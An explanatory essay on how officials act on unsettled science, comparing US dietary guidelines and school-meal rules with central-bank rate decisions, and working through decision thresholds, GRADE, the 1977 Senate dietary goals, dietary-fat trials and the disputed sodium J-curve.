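# Acting on unresolved science in dietary guidelines and central bank policy

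## Issuing binding guidance while experts disagree

Dietary guidelines are official advice on what a population should eat to stay healthy. Monetary policy is the management of interest rates and the money supply, chiefly to keep inflation low and steady, and most countries entrust it to a central bank. Officials in both fields must publish advice or set a rate on a schedule, while the scientists and economists who inform them still dispute what causes what.

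### Whom the Dietary Guidelines bind

In the United States, the Departments of Agriculture (USDA) and of Health and Human Services (HHS) publish the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The first edition appeared in 1980, and since 1990 Congress has required a new one at least every five years. Under the U.S. Code, each edition must rest on the "preponderance of the scientific and medical knowledge" current at the time, and every federal agency must promote it in any food, nutrition or health programme. This standard is modest, because the departments need the weight of current knowledge to support their guidance but do not need proof or consensus.

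Nobody has to eat as the Guidelines recommend, and few people try. The National Agricultural Law Center cites a 2022 federal health report in which 25.3% of adults had heard of MyPlate, the picture of a divided plate that USDA used to teach the Guidelines, and 8.3% had tried to follow it. The Guidelines take practical effect through the food that public programmes buy and serve. *Reach of Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, by the campaign group Center for Science in the Public Interest, counts eight nutrition programmes with a formal tie to the Guidelines, based on a search of federal statutes and regulations. The ties vary in strength. States that run federally funded meal projects for older people must serve meals that comply with the latest edition, while shelters for unaccompanied migrant children must provide adequate food and can follow the Guidelines as one way of doing so.

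The law requires school meals to be consistent with the goals of the latest edition of the dietary guidelines, but a new edition doesn't change menus until USDA writes it into a regulation. The departments released the 2025–2030 edition in January 2026. Three members of the advisory committee, the outside scientists who review the evidence before each edition, discussed it in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Understanding the new Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. One of them, Deirdre Tobias, objected that prioritizing animal protein and recommending full-fat dairy departed from the science.

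Eleven months later, on December 2, 2026, USDA proposed new school-meal standards with more protein and tighter limits on added sugar. After a 30-day comment period, the department can issue a final rule without a vote of Congress (Skinner, *How school lunch could change as USDA announces new rule*, 2026). The school-meal programmes serve more than nine billion meals a year. USDA's central estimate of the extra cost is $7.9 billion over five years, within a range of $4.8 billion to $13 billion (James, *RFK Jr.’s school lunch overhaul could leave families facing higher costs*, 2026). The central estimate averages about 18 cents a meal.

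### Whom a policy rate binds

A policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets directly. At the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. At the Bank of England, the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays on commercial banks' deposits with it. Households and shops don't borrow at either rate, but banks consider the policy rate when they price their own loans. A change in it therefore affects mortgages, credit cards, company borrowing and the exchange rate, and through them spending, jobs and prices. Economists call this chain of effects transmission.

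A family can ignore the food pyramid, but a firm that needs a loan can't avoid the going interest rate. A household with a fixed-rate mortgage can avoid it until refinancing, but the rate still affects the economy in which that household shops and works. Rate changes also take effect quickly. In September 2026 the FOMC voted 12–0 to raise its target range (Federal Reserve, 2026) by a quarter point, the first increase since 2023 (CBS News, *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*). Six weeks later the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, reported that credit had already tightened for some businesses and households (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). After eleven months, the new dietary advice had not yet changed any lunches through the proposed rule, and some of the rule's requirements would not take effect until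 July 2029.

### Why the disputes last

Decisive experiments are scarce in both fields. Researchers would have to assign thousands of people to different diets and keep them on those diets for decades to settle whether a lifelong diet prevents heart disease. A central bank cannot run the same year twice at two interest rates. Researchers in both fields therefore rely on records of what people and governments chose to do, which make it hard to separate cause from effect. People who eat as officials recommend also tend to smoke less and exercise more. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation occur together even if the rates are bringing inflation down.

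Delayed effects also make the evidence harder to interpret. Heart disease develops over decades. Most economists think a change in the policy rate has its main effect on inflation after a year or two, and by then oil prices, taxes and wars have also moved prices. Foods and nutrients act in combination, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, and a person who gives up one food eats something else in its place, so the effect of any single food is hard to isolate.

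These questions remain open despite long experience. In July 2026, more than a century after its founding, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced a task force to revisit how it understands the drivers of inflation.

### Leaving the old rule in place

When an official postpones a decision, the existing policy stays in force. Until USDA issues its final rule, schools will largely follow standards it wrote in 2024 for the previous edition of the Guidelines. Milk is an exception because Congress legislated on it separately, and USDA (2026) then issued a rule in May that allows schools to offer whole milk.

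The departments made a choice of this kind in 2020. Their advisory committee had recommended lowering the limit on added sugars from 10% of calories to 6%, and the limit on alcohol for men from two drinks a day to one. The committee's report is only advisory, and the departments kept the old limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, they accepted that the evidence favoured limiting both but found no preponderance of evidence for the new numbers. That reasoning puts the burden of proof on the proposed changes. But the statutory standard covers everything in an edition, so keeping the 10% limit requires the same support from current knowledge as lowering it to 6%.

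In October 2026 the FOMC voted 10–2 to hold its target range at 3.75 to 4%, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). Inflation had been above the Fed's 2% goal for nearly six years, and the committee said it held because more information would help it decide. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reports that the two dissenters wanted to raise rates.

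Holding an interest rate steady is itself a policy, because the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing can change even when the rate does not. If a central bank keeps its rate at 4% while expected inflation over the coming year rises from 2.5% to 3%, that cost falls from about 1.5% to 1%.

### Two errors and what they cost

Decision theory reduces the problem to a small table. Suppose a ministry must decide whether school kitchens should replace cooking fat A with cooking fat B, which some experts say is better for the heart and others dispute. The claim is either true or false, and the ministry can either switch or keep A. A loss function assigns each of the four combinations a number for how bad it is. In this example, with invented numbers, switching carries a loss of 10 for supplies and new recipes, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true and the kitchens keep A, the loss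 from the children's later heart disease is 100. If the claim is false, the two fats are equally healthy.

| Action | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to B | 10 | 10 |
| Keep A | 100 | 0 |

If the ministry acts on a false claim, it loses 10 unnecessarily. If it fails to act on a true one, it loses 100 instead of 10, an avoidable loss of 90. Suppose its advisers put the probability that the claim is true at 25%. Keeping A then has an expected loss of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0 = 25, while switching loses 10 whether or not the claim is true. The ministry should therefore switch, even though it believes the claim is three times as likely to be false as true.

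In general, let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the avoidable loss from acting on a false claim, and *M* the avoidable loss from failing to act on a true one. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In the example the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%.

Now suppose that if the claim is false, B is actually the less healthy fat, so the total loss from switching to it is 60. The expected loss from switching rises to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 60 = 47.5, while the expected loss from keeping A stays at 25. The threshold is now 60 / (60 + 90), or 40%, so the ministry should wait, even though the probability that the claim is true is still 25%. Two experts who agree about the science can therefore disagree about the policy, and calling the claim "unproven" does not settle the question for either of them.

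Policymakers seldom have every value in the table. USDA has estimated the costs of the proposed school-meal standards in detail, including $4.5 billion for food and $2.9 billion for labour. It predicts that children will eat better but, James reports, offers no estimate of how much obesity or diabetes the change would prevent, which leaves *M* blank. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins relied on judgment to fill that blank when telling reporters that the standards were worth the extra money. A single total also hides who pays and who benefits. The local authorities that run the meals would bear the extra costs, with no dedicated increase in their federal reimbursement under the proposal, while any health gains would go to the children.

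### Kinds of doubt, and the price of waiting

The figure of 25% combines different kinds of doubt. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the size of an effect within a model whose form everyone accepts. Economists may agree that higher rates reduce inflation by reducing spending, but not know whether a one-point rise lowers it by a tenth of a point or half a point. Model uncertainty is doubt about which of several rival models is right. If inflation comes from an interruption to energy supplies, a model in which excess spending drives prices may lead to poor policy even if economists estimate its parameters precisely. More data of the same kind usually narrows parameter uncertainty but may do little to reduce model uncertainty, because rival models can fit the same past data but imply different policies. Economists have developed formal methods of hedging between such models.

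The table also treats the choice as final, although officials can often act later. The loss from waiting depends on the feedback lag, the time between an action and evidence of whether it worked. In the first version of the table, suppose that the ministry can try fat B in a few schools at negligible cost and learn the truth after *n* years. If fat A is harmful, it does 5 units of damage a year, or 100 over twenty years. The full switch costs 10 whenever the ministry makes it. If the ministry runs the trial first and switches only if the claim proves true, its expected loss is 0.25 × (5*n* + 10).

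If the trial gives an answer in two years, its expected loss is 5, half the loss from switching at once, so the ministry should run it. If the answer takes six years, the two options are equal. If it takes ten, the trial's expected loss is 15 and the ministry should switch now, even though today's evidence is the same. The case for more research therefore depends on when the results will arrive. The FOMC's October hold resembles the two-year case in that the next decision comes soon, since the committee normally meets eight times a year. But the data that arrive between two meetings mostly describe the current state of the economy and contain much less information about whether the last rate change worked.

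Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost officials can undo the effects of an action or of a failure to act. The FOMC can cancel a rate rise at its next meeting, but that won't reopen a firm that went bankrupt in the meantime. USDA could withdraw its protein requirement after schools had bought extra refrigerators to meet it, but the schools would already have spent the money. The effects of inaction can be even harder to undo, because changing school menus later doesn't remove twenty years of damage to an artery.

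### Certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation

Advisers need a disciplined way to judge how far to trust an estimate. In health, the most widely used system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group of clinicians and methodologists began developing in 2000. For each outcome, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, while a very low rating means the true effect is probably substantially different from it.

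The rating starts from the type of study. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers record what people chose to eat, normally start at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down for any of five weaknesses:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that conflict with one another
- evidence about different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question
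- wide margins of error
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished

They can rate observational evidence higher if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Most evidence about long-term diet is observational, and GRADE rates the certainty of much of it as low or very low. Some nutrition researchers complain that a scale built around clinical trials is unfair to a field where long trials are rarely feasible. Defenders of GRADE answer that the difficulty of running a better study does not make the existing one more trustworthy. The defenders are right about certainty, but that does not mean officials should ignore evidence with a low rating. GRADE itself separates how certain the evidence is from whether to act on it.

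A panel using GRADE judges separately whether its recommendation is strong or weak (many panels prefer "conditional" to "weak"). The factors it considers include the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what the people affected value, and cost. A panel may be highly certain about a drug's benefits and side effects and still recommend it only weakly, because the two nearly balance and patients weigh them differently. GRADE's developers generally discourage strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, but they make exceptions, for instance where a treatment might save someone who would otherwise die, or where an option with modest benefits might cause catastrophic harm.

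In the ministry's table, certainty bears on *p*, while the strength of a recommendation also depends on the losses. A low certainty rating means that better studies may move the estimate a long way in either direction, which is different from a low *p*. The word "strong" can confuse readers because reviewers for the US Guidelines use it to describe evidence, which they grade as strong, moderate or limited. Central banks have no common scale for grading evidence.

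GRADE was developed in clinical medicine, where a doctor can act on a weak recommendation by explaining the options and letting the patient choose. But a school kitchen cooks one lunch for everyone, and an economy has one policy rate, so the officials who decide either must make a single choice for people who would weigh the same uncertain evidence differently.

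## The 1977 decision to issue national dietary goals

Before 1977, official American dietary advice was mainly about getting enough nutrients. Since 1943 the Food and Nutrition Board, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, had published Recommended Dietary Allowances, the amounts of essential nutrients that meet the known needs of nearly all healthy people. In January 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, a temporary committee under George McGovern of South Dakota, published *Dietary Goals for the United States*, in which it urged Americans to eat less of several things and set numerical targets.

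### From hunger to heart disease

The Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs dated from 1968 and spent its early years on hunger. Mark Hegsted, a Harvard professor of nutrition who advised the committee, recalls in *Washington- Dietary Guidelines*, a memoir from the early 1990s, that by about 1975 the food programmes had grown too large to expand much further and the committee was losing momentum. Its staff turned to chronic disease and organised the *Diet Related to Killer Diseases* hearings, which opened in July 1976. Hegsted testified that Americans should eat less meat, fat, cholesterol and sugar, and more fruit, vegetables and cereals. The goals that emerged were nearly the same as his recommendations.

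A staff member, Nick Mottern, wrote the draft. Hegsted considered sending it to the Food and Nutrition Board, but the Senate was about to disband the committee and the Board could not have finished a review in time. He therefore removed or changed what seemed wrong or unsupportable and backed the goals, though he thought the report itself was not very strong. Some dates in the memoir are wrong, but if this part is right, the Senate's timetable determined how much independent review the goals received.

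McGovern released the report on January 14, 1977, and linked diet to six of the ten leading causes of death. He hoped it would have an effect like that of the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Many people had quit because of that report and manufacturers had changed their cigarettes, though it had not ended smoking.

### The numbers, and what changed by December

The Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs published *Dietary Goals for the United States, Second Edition* (1977) eleven months later, after further hearings that included sessions for meat and egg producers. This edition gave most of the figures as the midpoint of a range.

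| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Total fat | 30% of energy, down from about 40% | 30% (range 27–33%) |
| Saturated fat | 10% of energy | 10% (8–12%) |
| Cholesterol | 300 mg a day | 300 mg a day (250–350 mg) |
| Carbohydrate | 55–60% of energy | 48% from complex carbohydrates and naturally occurring sugars |
| Sugar | 15% of energy, counting all sugars | 10%, counting only refined and processed sugars (8–12%) |
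| Salt | 3 g a day | 5 g a day (4–6 g) |
| Body weight | No goal | Consume only as many calories as you use |

The sugar goal is much lower in the second edition mainly because the new definition excludes sugars occurring naturally in fruit, vegetables and milk. The committee estimated that these supplied 6% of energy. If that stayed the same, the new goal allowed 16% of energy from all sugars, about the same as the old goal.

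The committee loosened the salt goal after further review. It decided that 3 grams or even 2 was probably justified for people at high risk with raised blood pressure, but that 5 grams was more appropriate for everyone else. The evidence on salt is still disputed.

The first edition had also told consumers to eat less meat and more poultry and fish. The second told them to eat less animal fat and to choose "meats, poultry and fish which will reduce saturated fat intake". The meat industry had protested. Senator Bob Dole of Kansas, who had called the report a valuable public service in Dole (1977), *Opening Statement of Senator Bob Dole*, welcomed the removal of the advice to eat less meat. Hegsted agreed with the original advice but did not defend it, knowing there was very little direct evidence for it. Political pressure and weak evidence both favoured the change, so it is unclear from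 the change alone which was decisive.

Three senators, Charles Percy, Richard Schweiker and Edward Zorinsky, stated their reservations at the front of the second edition. Percy had warned in the first edition that without action Americans would "eat themselves to poor health". The three senators found no consensus on whether the general public should restrict cholesterol, or on what benefit the diet would bring. They noted that Canada's health department had reversed its position in October 1977 and concluded that most people did not need a low-cholesterol diet. They also doubted the baseline figures, which were based on food sold and so included fat that people trimmed off, cooked away or threw out.

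The senators wanted the two pages that listed the goals to state in bold print that the value of dietary change remained controversial. The committee added a softer statement there, acknowledging the controversy and the lack of any guarantee but telling readers that the goals would "increase the probability of improved protection" from the killer diseases.

### The case for acting

McGovern told one critic, the biochemist Robert Olson, that unlike research scientists, senators could not wait for the last piece of evidence. The first edition quoted Canada's health minister, Marc Lalonde, who said that scientists could debate butter and eggs endlessly, but some health problems were too pressing to wait for the debate to end. The committee put deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease at 850,000 a year.

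That reasoning explains why a government might act before the science is settled, but not why it should act on this particular advice. Hegsted addressed the second point at the January press conference, arguing that the existing American diet was an accident of affluence, farm productivity and the food industry. Nobody had designed it for health, and its risks were "demonstrably large". The question was therefore "not why should we change our diet but why not?" Hegsted could identify no risk in eating less meat, fat, sugar and salt and more fruit, vegetables, unsaturated fat and cereals, and expected important benefits. In Lancaster Farming (1977), a farm newspaper, a committee staff member likewise assured the meat industry that the recommendations might help and would certainly do no harm.

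Critics treated the current diet as the default and asked for proof before changing it. Hegsted shifted the burden of proof by arguing that an unplanned diet should not be the default.

### The case against

The scientific dispute centred on whether lowering blood cholesterol would prevent heart attacks. Robert Levy, director of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, addressed this at a hearing in February 1977, and the committee reprinted his testimony in the second edition. Levy was confident that diet could lower blood cholesterol by 10 to 15% and that people with high blood cholesterol had more heart attacks. The circumstantial evidence that lowering it would prevent heart attacks was strong, and included experiments in which a changed diet reversed artery disease in monkeys and other primates, but no clinical trial had shown a difference in heart attacks or deaths. Levy thought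 researchers had underestimated how hard such an effect would be to demonstrate, and he favoured prevention despite the lack of proof.

Edward Ahrens, a professor of medicine at Rockefeller University, called advice to the public "premature, hence unwise". Olson pleaded for more research first. The American Medical Association wrote to the committee that the evidence of benefit was not conclusive and that the goals might do harm.

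Ahrens and the Association also objected to giving everyone the same advice. They wanted doctors to identify patients at risk and advise them individually. Hegsted's answer relied on what epidemiologists call the prevention paradox, in which a small change in each person's risk can prevent a great deal of disease across a population, even though most people who make the change gain little or nothing. One witness had put coronary deaths at close to 700,000 a year. If the goals cut them by 10%, they would save about 70,000 lives a year, or one for roughly every 3,000 Americans, though a doctor seeing one patient would hardly notice the benefit.

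Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, objected on different grounds. He told Congress that the government had no clear right to propose to the American people a "vast nutritional experiment, with themselves as subjects" on so little evidence of benefit. In Handler's view, the choice depended on values, and scientists who argued strongly for either side were expressing their own. He was right that no measurement could settle how much proof the public was owed. But continuing with the old diet also exposed people to a risk of unknown size without their consent.

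In 1980 the Academy's Food and Nutrition Board published *Toward Healthful Diets*. As Hegsted summarises it, the Board found too little evidence to recommend that the general public cut fat and cholesterol, and told people to consult their doctors. This put the Academy, the government's chartered scientific adviser, at odds with the departments, which had just issued the first Dietary Guidelines.

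Both camps had tried to influence who reviewed the goals. In August 1977 a USDA official had asked the Academy to have the Board assess them. Hegsted, who was about to join USDA, agreed with a colleague there that the Board should not be allowed to do it because several members were known opponents, and the department withdrew the request. Handler then paid for the study from the Academy's own funds. Hegsted believed that Handler had helped fill the Board with opponents, and critics repeatedly raised Olson's membership of the Egg Board. The Academy also drew criticism when its advice changed. GAO (1984), the audit office of Congress, recorded that some critics faulted *Toward Healthful Diets* for doubting the benefits of dietary change, while others faulted a later Academy report on cancer for suggesting changes without enough evidence.

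Hegsted and colleagues relied on a panel of the American Society for Clinical Nutrition, chaired by Ahrens. Its members scored the evidence for each link between diet and disease out of 100. Alcohol and liver disease averaged 88. Saturated fat and atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries, averaged 58, and dietary cholesterol 62, with wide disagreement among the members. Hegsted took averages above 50 as reasonable support for general advice. Ahrens had the same scores but kept opposing such advice, including at congressional hearings in 1980. The scores could not settle their disagreement, because it was about how much evidence public advice requires.

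### What the trials had found

Decades later, *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines* (Harcombe, Baker and colleagues, 2015) pooled the trials published before Britain issued similar advice in 1983. The six trials had 2,467 participants, all men. In each trial, researchers assigned some men to a diet with less fat or different fat and compared them with a control group. In total, 370 men died in the diet groups and 370 in the control groups.

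The risk ratio for death from any cause in the diet groups compared with the control groups was 0.996 (95% confidence interval 0.865 to 1.147), where 1 means no difference. For death from coronary heart disease, it was 0.989 (0.784 to 1.247). Blood cholesterol fell by about 13% in the diet groups and 6% in the control groups. Harcombe and colleagues concluded that governments had advised 276 million people without support from randomised trials.

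They are right on the narrow point, and Levy had told the committee much the same in 1977. But the pooled result does not show that the diet was useless. The interval for coronary deaths runs from a 22% reduction to a 25% increase, so the trials could have missed a benefit worth tens of thousands of lives a year, or a harm of similar size. The trials also enrolled the wrong people for the purpose. None included women, and five of the six included only men who already had heart disease. Such men often stop smoking, lose weight and exercise more whichever group they are in, which obscures the effect of the diet. Only the Los Angeles Veterans study included men without heart disease, who made up about four-fifths of its 846 participants.

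The trials also did not test the advice itself. Five of the six tested neither a diet with 30% of energy from fat nor one with 10% from saturated fat. The sixth, the Sydney Diet Heart Study, set saturated fat at 10%, and 39 of the 221 men on its diet died, compared with 28 of the 237 in the control group. But its diet had one and a half times as much polyunsaturated fat as the goals recommended, and its results came out in 1978, too late for either edition of the goals. Without Sydney, the raw totals are 331 deaths among 1,006 men on the diets and 342 among 1,003 controls. That small difference could easily be chance, and Harcombe and colleagues found no significant effect whichever single study they left out.

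Other critics reply that most of the trials relied on giving men advice, which changes eating habits only a little, whereas national guidance can change what manufacturers sell. They also say that some reviews with different rules for including trials have found a benefit from replacing saturated with polyunsaturated fat. In FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'*, the nutrition professor Christine Williams objected that the relevant question in 2015 was whether all the evidence to date supported the guidelines. That is the right test for keeping advice in force, but whether the committee was justified in 1977 depends on what it could have known then and how safe the change was.

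### Whether the change was harmless

The threshold for acting is *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from acting on a false claim and *M* is the loss from failing to act on a true one. Hegsted in effect set *F* at zero, so any chance of benefit would justify the advice, however poor the trials. If *F* is a tenth of *M*, the chance of benefit must exceed 9%, and if *F* is half of *M*, it must exceed 33%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the advice was harmless, which needed its own evidence. The prevention paradox also applies to harm, so an injury to one person in 3,000 would cancel the gain of 70,000 lives a year.

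The committee considered whether its advice could cause harm. Some witnesses warned that eating more cereals and vegetables might cause mineral deficiencies, and the committee replied in the second edition that "no physical or mental harm could result" for the general public. But it made exceptions for particular groups. It advised against low-fat dairy products for young children, suggested easing the cholesterol limit for children, the elderly and women before menopause so that they could eat more eggs, and noted that meat helped to prevent anaemia in teenagers and younger women. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the advice could harm some people who followed it.

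The safety of the change also depended on what people ate instead. By the committee's figures, meeting the goals meant cutting fat by 12 percentage points of energy and refined sugar by 8, and raising complex carbohydrates and naturally occurring sugars by 20. On 2,000 calories a day, that means replacing 400 calories of fat and refined sugar with fruit, vegetables and grains. Hegsted had vouched only for this diet. Someone who instead replaced the 240 calories of fat with soft drinks and biscuits would meet the fat goal but raise refined sugar from 18% of energy to 30%.

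The advice to replace some saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat carried a similar risk. Many margarines and shortenings contained vegetable oil that manufacturers had hardened by a chemical process called hydrogenation. The committee warned that these products were a source of saturated fat, and its list of unanswered research questions included whether hydrogenation contributed to heart disease. Having left that question open, the committee could not consistently rule out harm from whatever people ate in place of butter. Later research established that the trans fats formed by partial hydrogenation raise the risk of heart disease.

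*The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA* reports that, in national surveys, fat fell from 36.7% of men's energy intake in 1976–1980 to 32.3% in 1999–2000, with a similar fall for women. But people ate more in total, so the quantity of fat appears to have risen slightly. *Alternative Dietary Patterns for Americans*, which favours low-carbohydrate diets, quotes the Guidelines' advisory committee, which worried in 2000 that low-fat advice could lead people to eat too many calories as carbohydrate. Williams, who defended the guidelines against Harcombe and colleagues, also thought concern that sugars had replaced saturated fat was justifiable. The surveys cannot show whether the advice caused people to eat more, because incomes, portion sizes, food prices and much else changed over the same twenty years.

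## Salt reduction for whole populations while the studies conflict

The Senate committee's final 1977 goal was 5 grams of salt a day, which contains about 2 grams of sodium. The World Health Organization recommends the same ceiling today, and the US Dietary Guidelines allow adults 2.3 grams of sodium. Americans eat about 3.4 grams. Most researchers accept that very salty diets cause strokes and heart attacks, but they disagree about whether cutting sodium intake from 3.4 grams to 2.3 prevents disease, makes no difference or does harm.

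### From sodium to stroke

The policy assumes that eating less sodium lowers blood pressure, and that lower blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks. Randomised trials support both steps, but most test only one of them. *Updated Cardiovascular Prevention Guideline of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* (2019) cites a pooled analysis in which people who cut sodium by 1.75 grams a day lowered their systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, by an average of 4.2 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The average drop was larger, at 5.4 mmHg, in people with high blood pressure. The evidence that lower pressure prevents disease comes largely from drug trials. In 2021 the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 48 such trials and found that a fall of 5 mmHg cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%.

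Together these figures suggest that eating one gram less sodium a day lowers pressure by 2.4 mmHg and prevents about 5% of events. The calculation assumes that lowering pressure through diet protects people as well as lowering it with a pill, and that eating little salt does no harm in other ways. It also assumes that people keep to the diet. In the second of the two American Trials of Hypertension Prevention, counselling people to eat less salt lowered their systolic pressure by 2.9 mmHg after six months but only 1.2 mmHg after three years.

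Few trials have tested whether eating less salt prevents cardiovascular disease. Researchers traced participants in both Trials of Hypertension Prevention for years after the counselling ended. According to *A Novel Just-in-Time Contextual Mobile App Intervention to Reduce Sodium Intake*, the people assigned to eat less salt had a 25% lower risk of cardiovascular disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 43% lower. This is the best randomised evidence for cutting sodium alone, and the interval only just excludes no effect.

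### A small shift for everyone

A 5% reduction in risk matters more to a government than to a patient, because of the prevention paradox that Hegsted relied on in 1977. In a hypothetical population of a million adults, the 100,000 at high risk have 2,000 heart attacks and strokes a year, and the other 900,000 have 4,500. If doctors find and treat half the high-risk group with drugs that cut risk by a quarter, they prevent 250 of these a year. If food companies remove enough salt to cut everyone's risk by 5%, they prevent 325 without anyone having to visit a doctor, and a country can do this as well as treating the high-risk group.

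Lowering a population's average salt intake also lowers the intake of people who already eat little salt, so if low intake is dangerous, a national programme harms many people who were never at risk from eating too much.

### The PURE study

The main evidence for that danger comes from the Prospective Urban Rural Epidemiology (PURE) study. *Urinary Sodium and Potassium Excretion, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Events* (O'Donnell, Mente and colleagues, 2014) reports on 101,945 people in 17 countries, followed for an average of 3.7 years. The researchers estimated each person's sodium intake from urine, since the body excretes most of the sodium it takes in. During the study, 3,317 people died or had a major cardiovascular event.

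The risk of death or a major event was lowest between 3 and 6 grams of sodium a day. Compared with people at 4 to 6 grams, those at 7 grams or more had 15% higher odds (95% confidence interval 2% to 30%), and those below 3 grams had 27% higher odds (12% to 44%). Researchers call this pattern a J-curve. The result at the low end is surprising because these people had the lowest blood pressure in the study. One proposed explanation is that severe salt restriction activates the renin-angiotensin system, a set of hormones that raise blood pressure and make the body retain salt.

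If the J-curve is real, current policy sets the wrong target, because both the WHO and the American limits fall in the range where O'Donnell and colleagues found extra risk.

### How a straight line can look like a J

Critics think the low end of the curve is an artefact, and they mainly suspect reverse causation. People who feel unwell eat less, and doctors tell patients with heart disease to avoid salt, so illness can cause low intake. The invented figures below show how this could produce the artefact. Among healthy people, risk rises steadily with sodium. Ill people have a high risk whatever they eat, and many have cut down on salt.

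| | Low sodium | Middle | High sodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 9,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Events per 1,000 healthy people | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Ill people | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Events per 1,000 ill people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Events per 1,000 in the whole group | 15.0 | 13.0 | 14.9 |

A researcher who sees only the bottom row would conclude that very low and very high salt intake are both dangerous, although no one in the example benefits from eating more salt.

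O'Donnell and colleagues tested for reverse causation by excluding people with cardiovascular disease or cancer, then people who had an event in the first two years. The extra risk below 3 grams remained, which counts against a simple version of that explanation. But such exclusions remove only people whose illness researchers know about, and people can be frail for much longer than two years before they die of it.

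The sodium measurements may also be wrong. A full day's urine gives a good reading of that day's sodium, but collecting it from 100,000 people is hard, so the PURE researchers took one morning sample from each person. They converted it to a daily figure with the Kawasaki formula, which also uses age, sex, height and weight. Random errors would usually flatten a straight-line relationship between sodium and deaths without bending it. Systematic errors could bend it, because age and build predict death on their own. The table would be the same if the 1,000 ill people in the low group had never cut down on salt and the formula had put them there by mistake.

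He, Campbell and colleagues tested this in *Errors in estimating usual sodium intake by the Kawasaki formula alter its relationship with mortality* (2018). They used data from 2,974 people in the Trials of Hypertension Prevention who had given several full-day urine collections. Deaths rose roughly linearly with measured sodium, but when the researchers applied the Kawasaki formula to the same people, the relationship became J-shaped. The study is small, but it shows that the formula can produce the disputed shape.

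### Studies with repeated collections

Salt intake varies widely from day to day, so several full-day urine collections measure a person's usual intake better than one. An early study of this kind, by Cook, Appel and Whelton, followed 2,275 people from the same trials who had not received the salt counselling. Risk rose by 17% for each extra gram of sodium a day, a result of borderline statistical significance. PACE-CME's *No evidence for a J-curve for association between sodium intake and CVD* (2014) reports that risk kept falling as intake dropped to 1.5 grams a day, though very few participants ate so little.

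*24-Hour Urinary Sodium and Potassium Excretion and Cardiovascular Risk* (Ma, He, Hu and colleagues, 2021) combined data from six groups totalling 10,709 generally healthy adults, each of whom had given at least two full-day urine collections. Over a median of 8.8 years, 571 had a heart attack, a stroke or an operation to restore blood flow to the heart. Each extra gram of sodium a day was associated with an 18% higher risk (8% to 29%), and the quarter who ate the most sodium had a 60% higher risk than the quarter who ate the least.

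PURE's results conflict directly with those of Ma and colleagues. People in PURE's lowest group averaged 2.4 grams of sodium a day, and those in its reference group averaged 4.9. If the linear relationship that Ma and colleagues found applied to PURE, the lowest group would have had about a third less cardiovascular disease than the reference group. Instead, O'Donnell and colleagues found that the lowest group's odds of a major cardiovascular event were 30% higher.

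The studies that found a straight-line relationship measured intake better, but they have weaknesses too. About 2,200 of the participants came from the trials that Cook and colleagues had already analysed, so the two results are not independent. Only a tenth of the participants ate less than 2.1 grams, so very low intakes are almost untested. The 18% increase in risk per gram is about three times the effect expected from the blood-pressure trials. Decades of salty food may do more damage than a few years of drugs can undo, or people who eat less salt may be healthier in ways the researchers did not measure.

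Defenders of the J-curve can also point to results that do not depend on a formula. *Sodium Intake and Health* cites a meta-analysis by Graudal and colleagues that found extra risk below 2.7 grams and above 5 grams, regardless of how the original researchers measured sodium. Some studies of diabetic patients that used 24-hour urine collections found more deaths at low intake, according to *The relation between urinary sodium and potassium excretion*. However, full-day collections do not prevent reverse causation, and diabetic patients have more reason than most people to change their diets.

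Large studies still conflict. *Sex-specific associations between sodium and potassium intake and overall and cause-specific mortality* reports that deaths rose with sodium intake among more than 400,000 Americans. In UK Biobank, a British study of similar size that relied on estimated sodium excretion, researchers found no significant link with cardiovascular events and a J-shaped link with deaths. A 2026 review, *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*, concludes that the association looks roughly linear when researchers collect urine repeatedly. The evidence better supports a linear association for intakes between about 2.3 and 5 grams of sodium a day. Neither side has much evidence for intakes below 2.3 grams.

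### Two panels and two literatures

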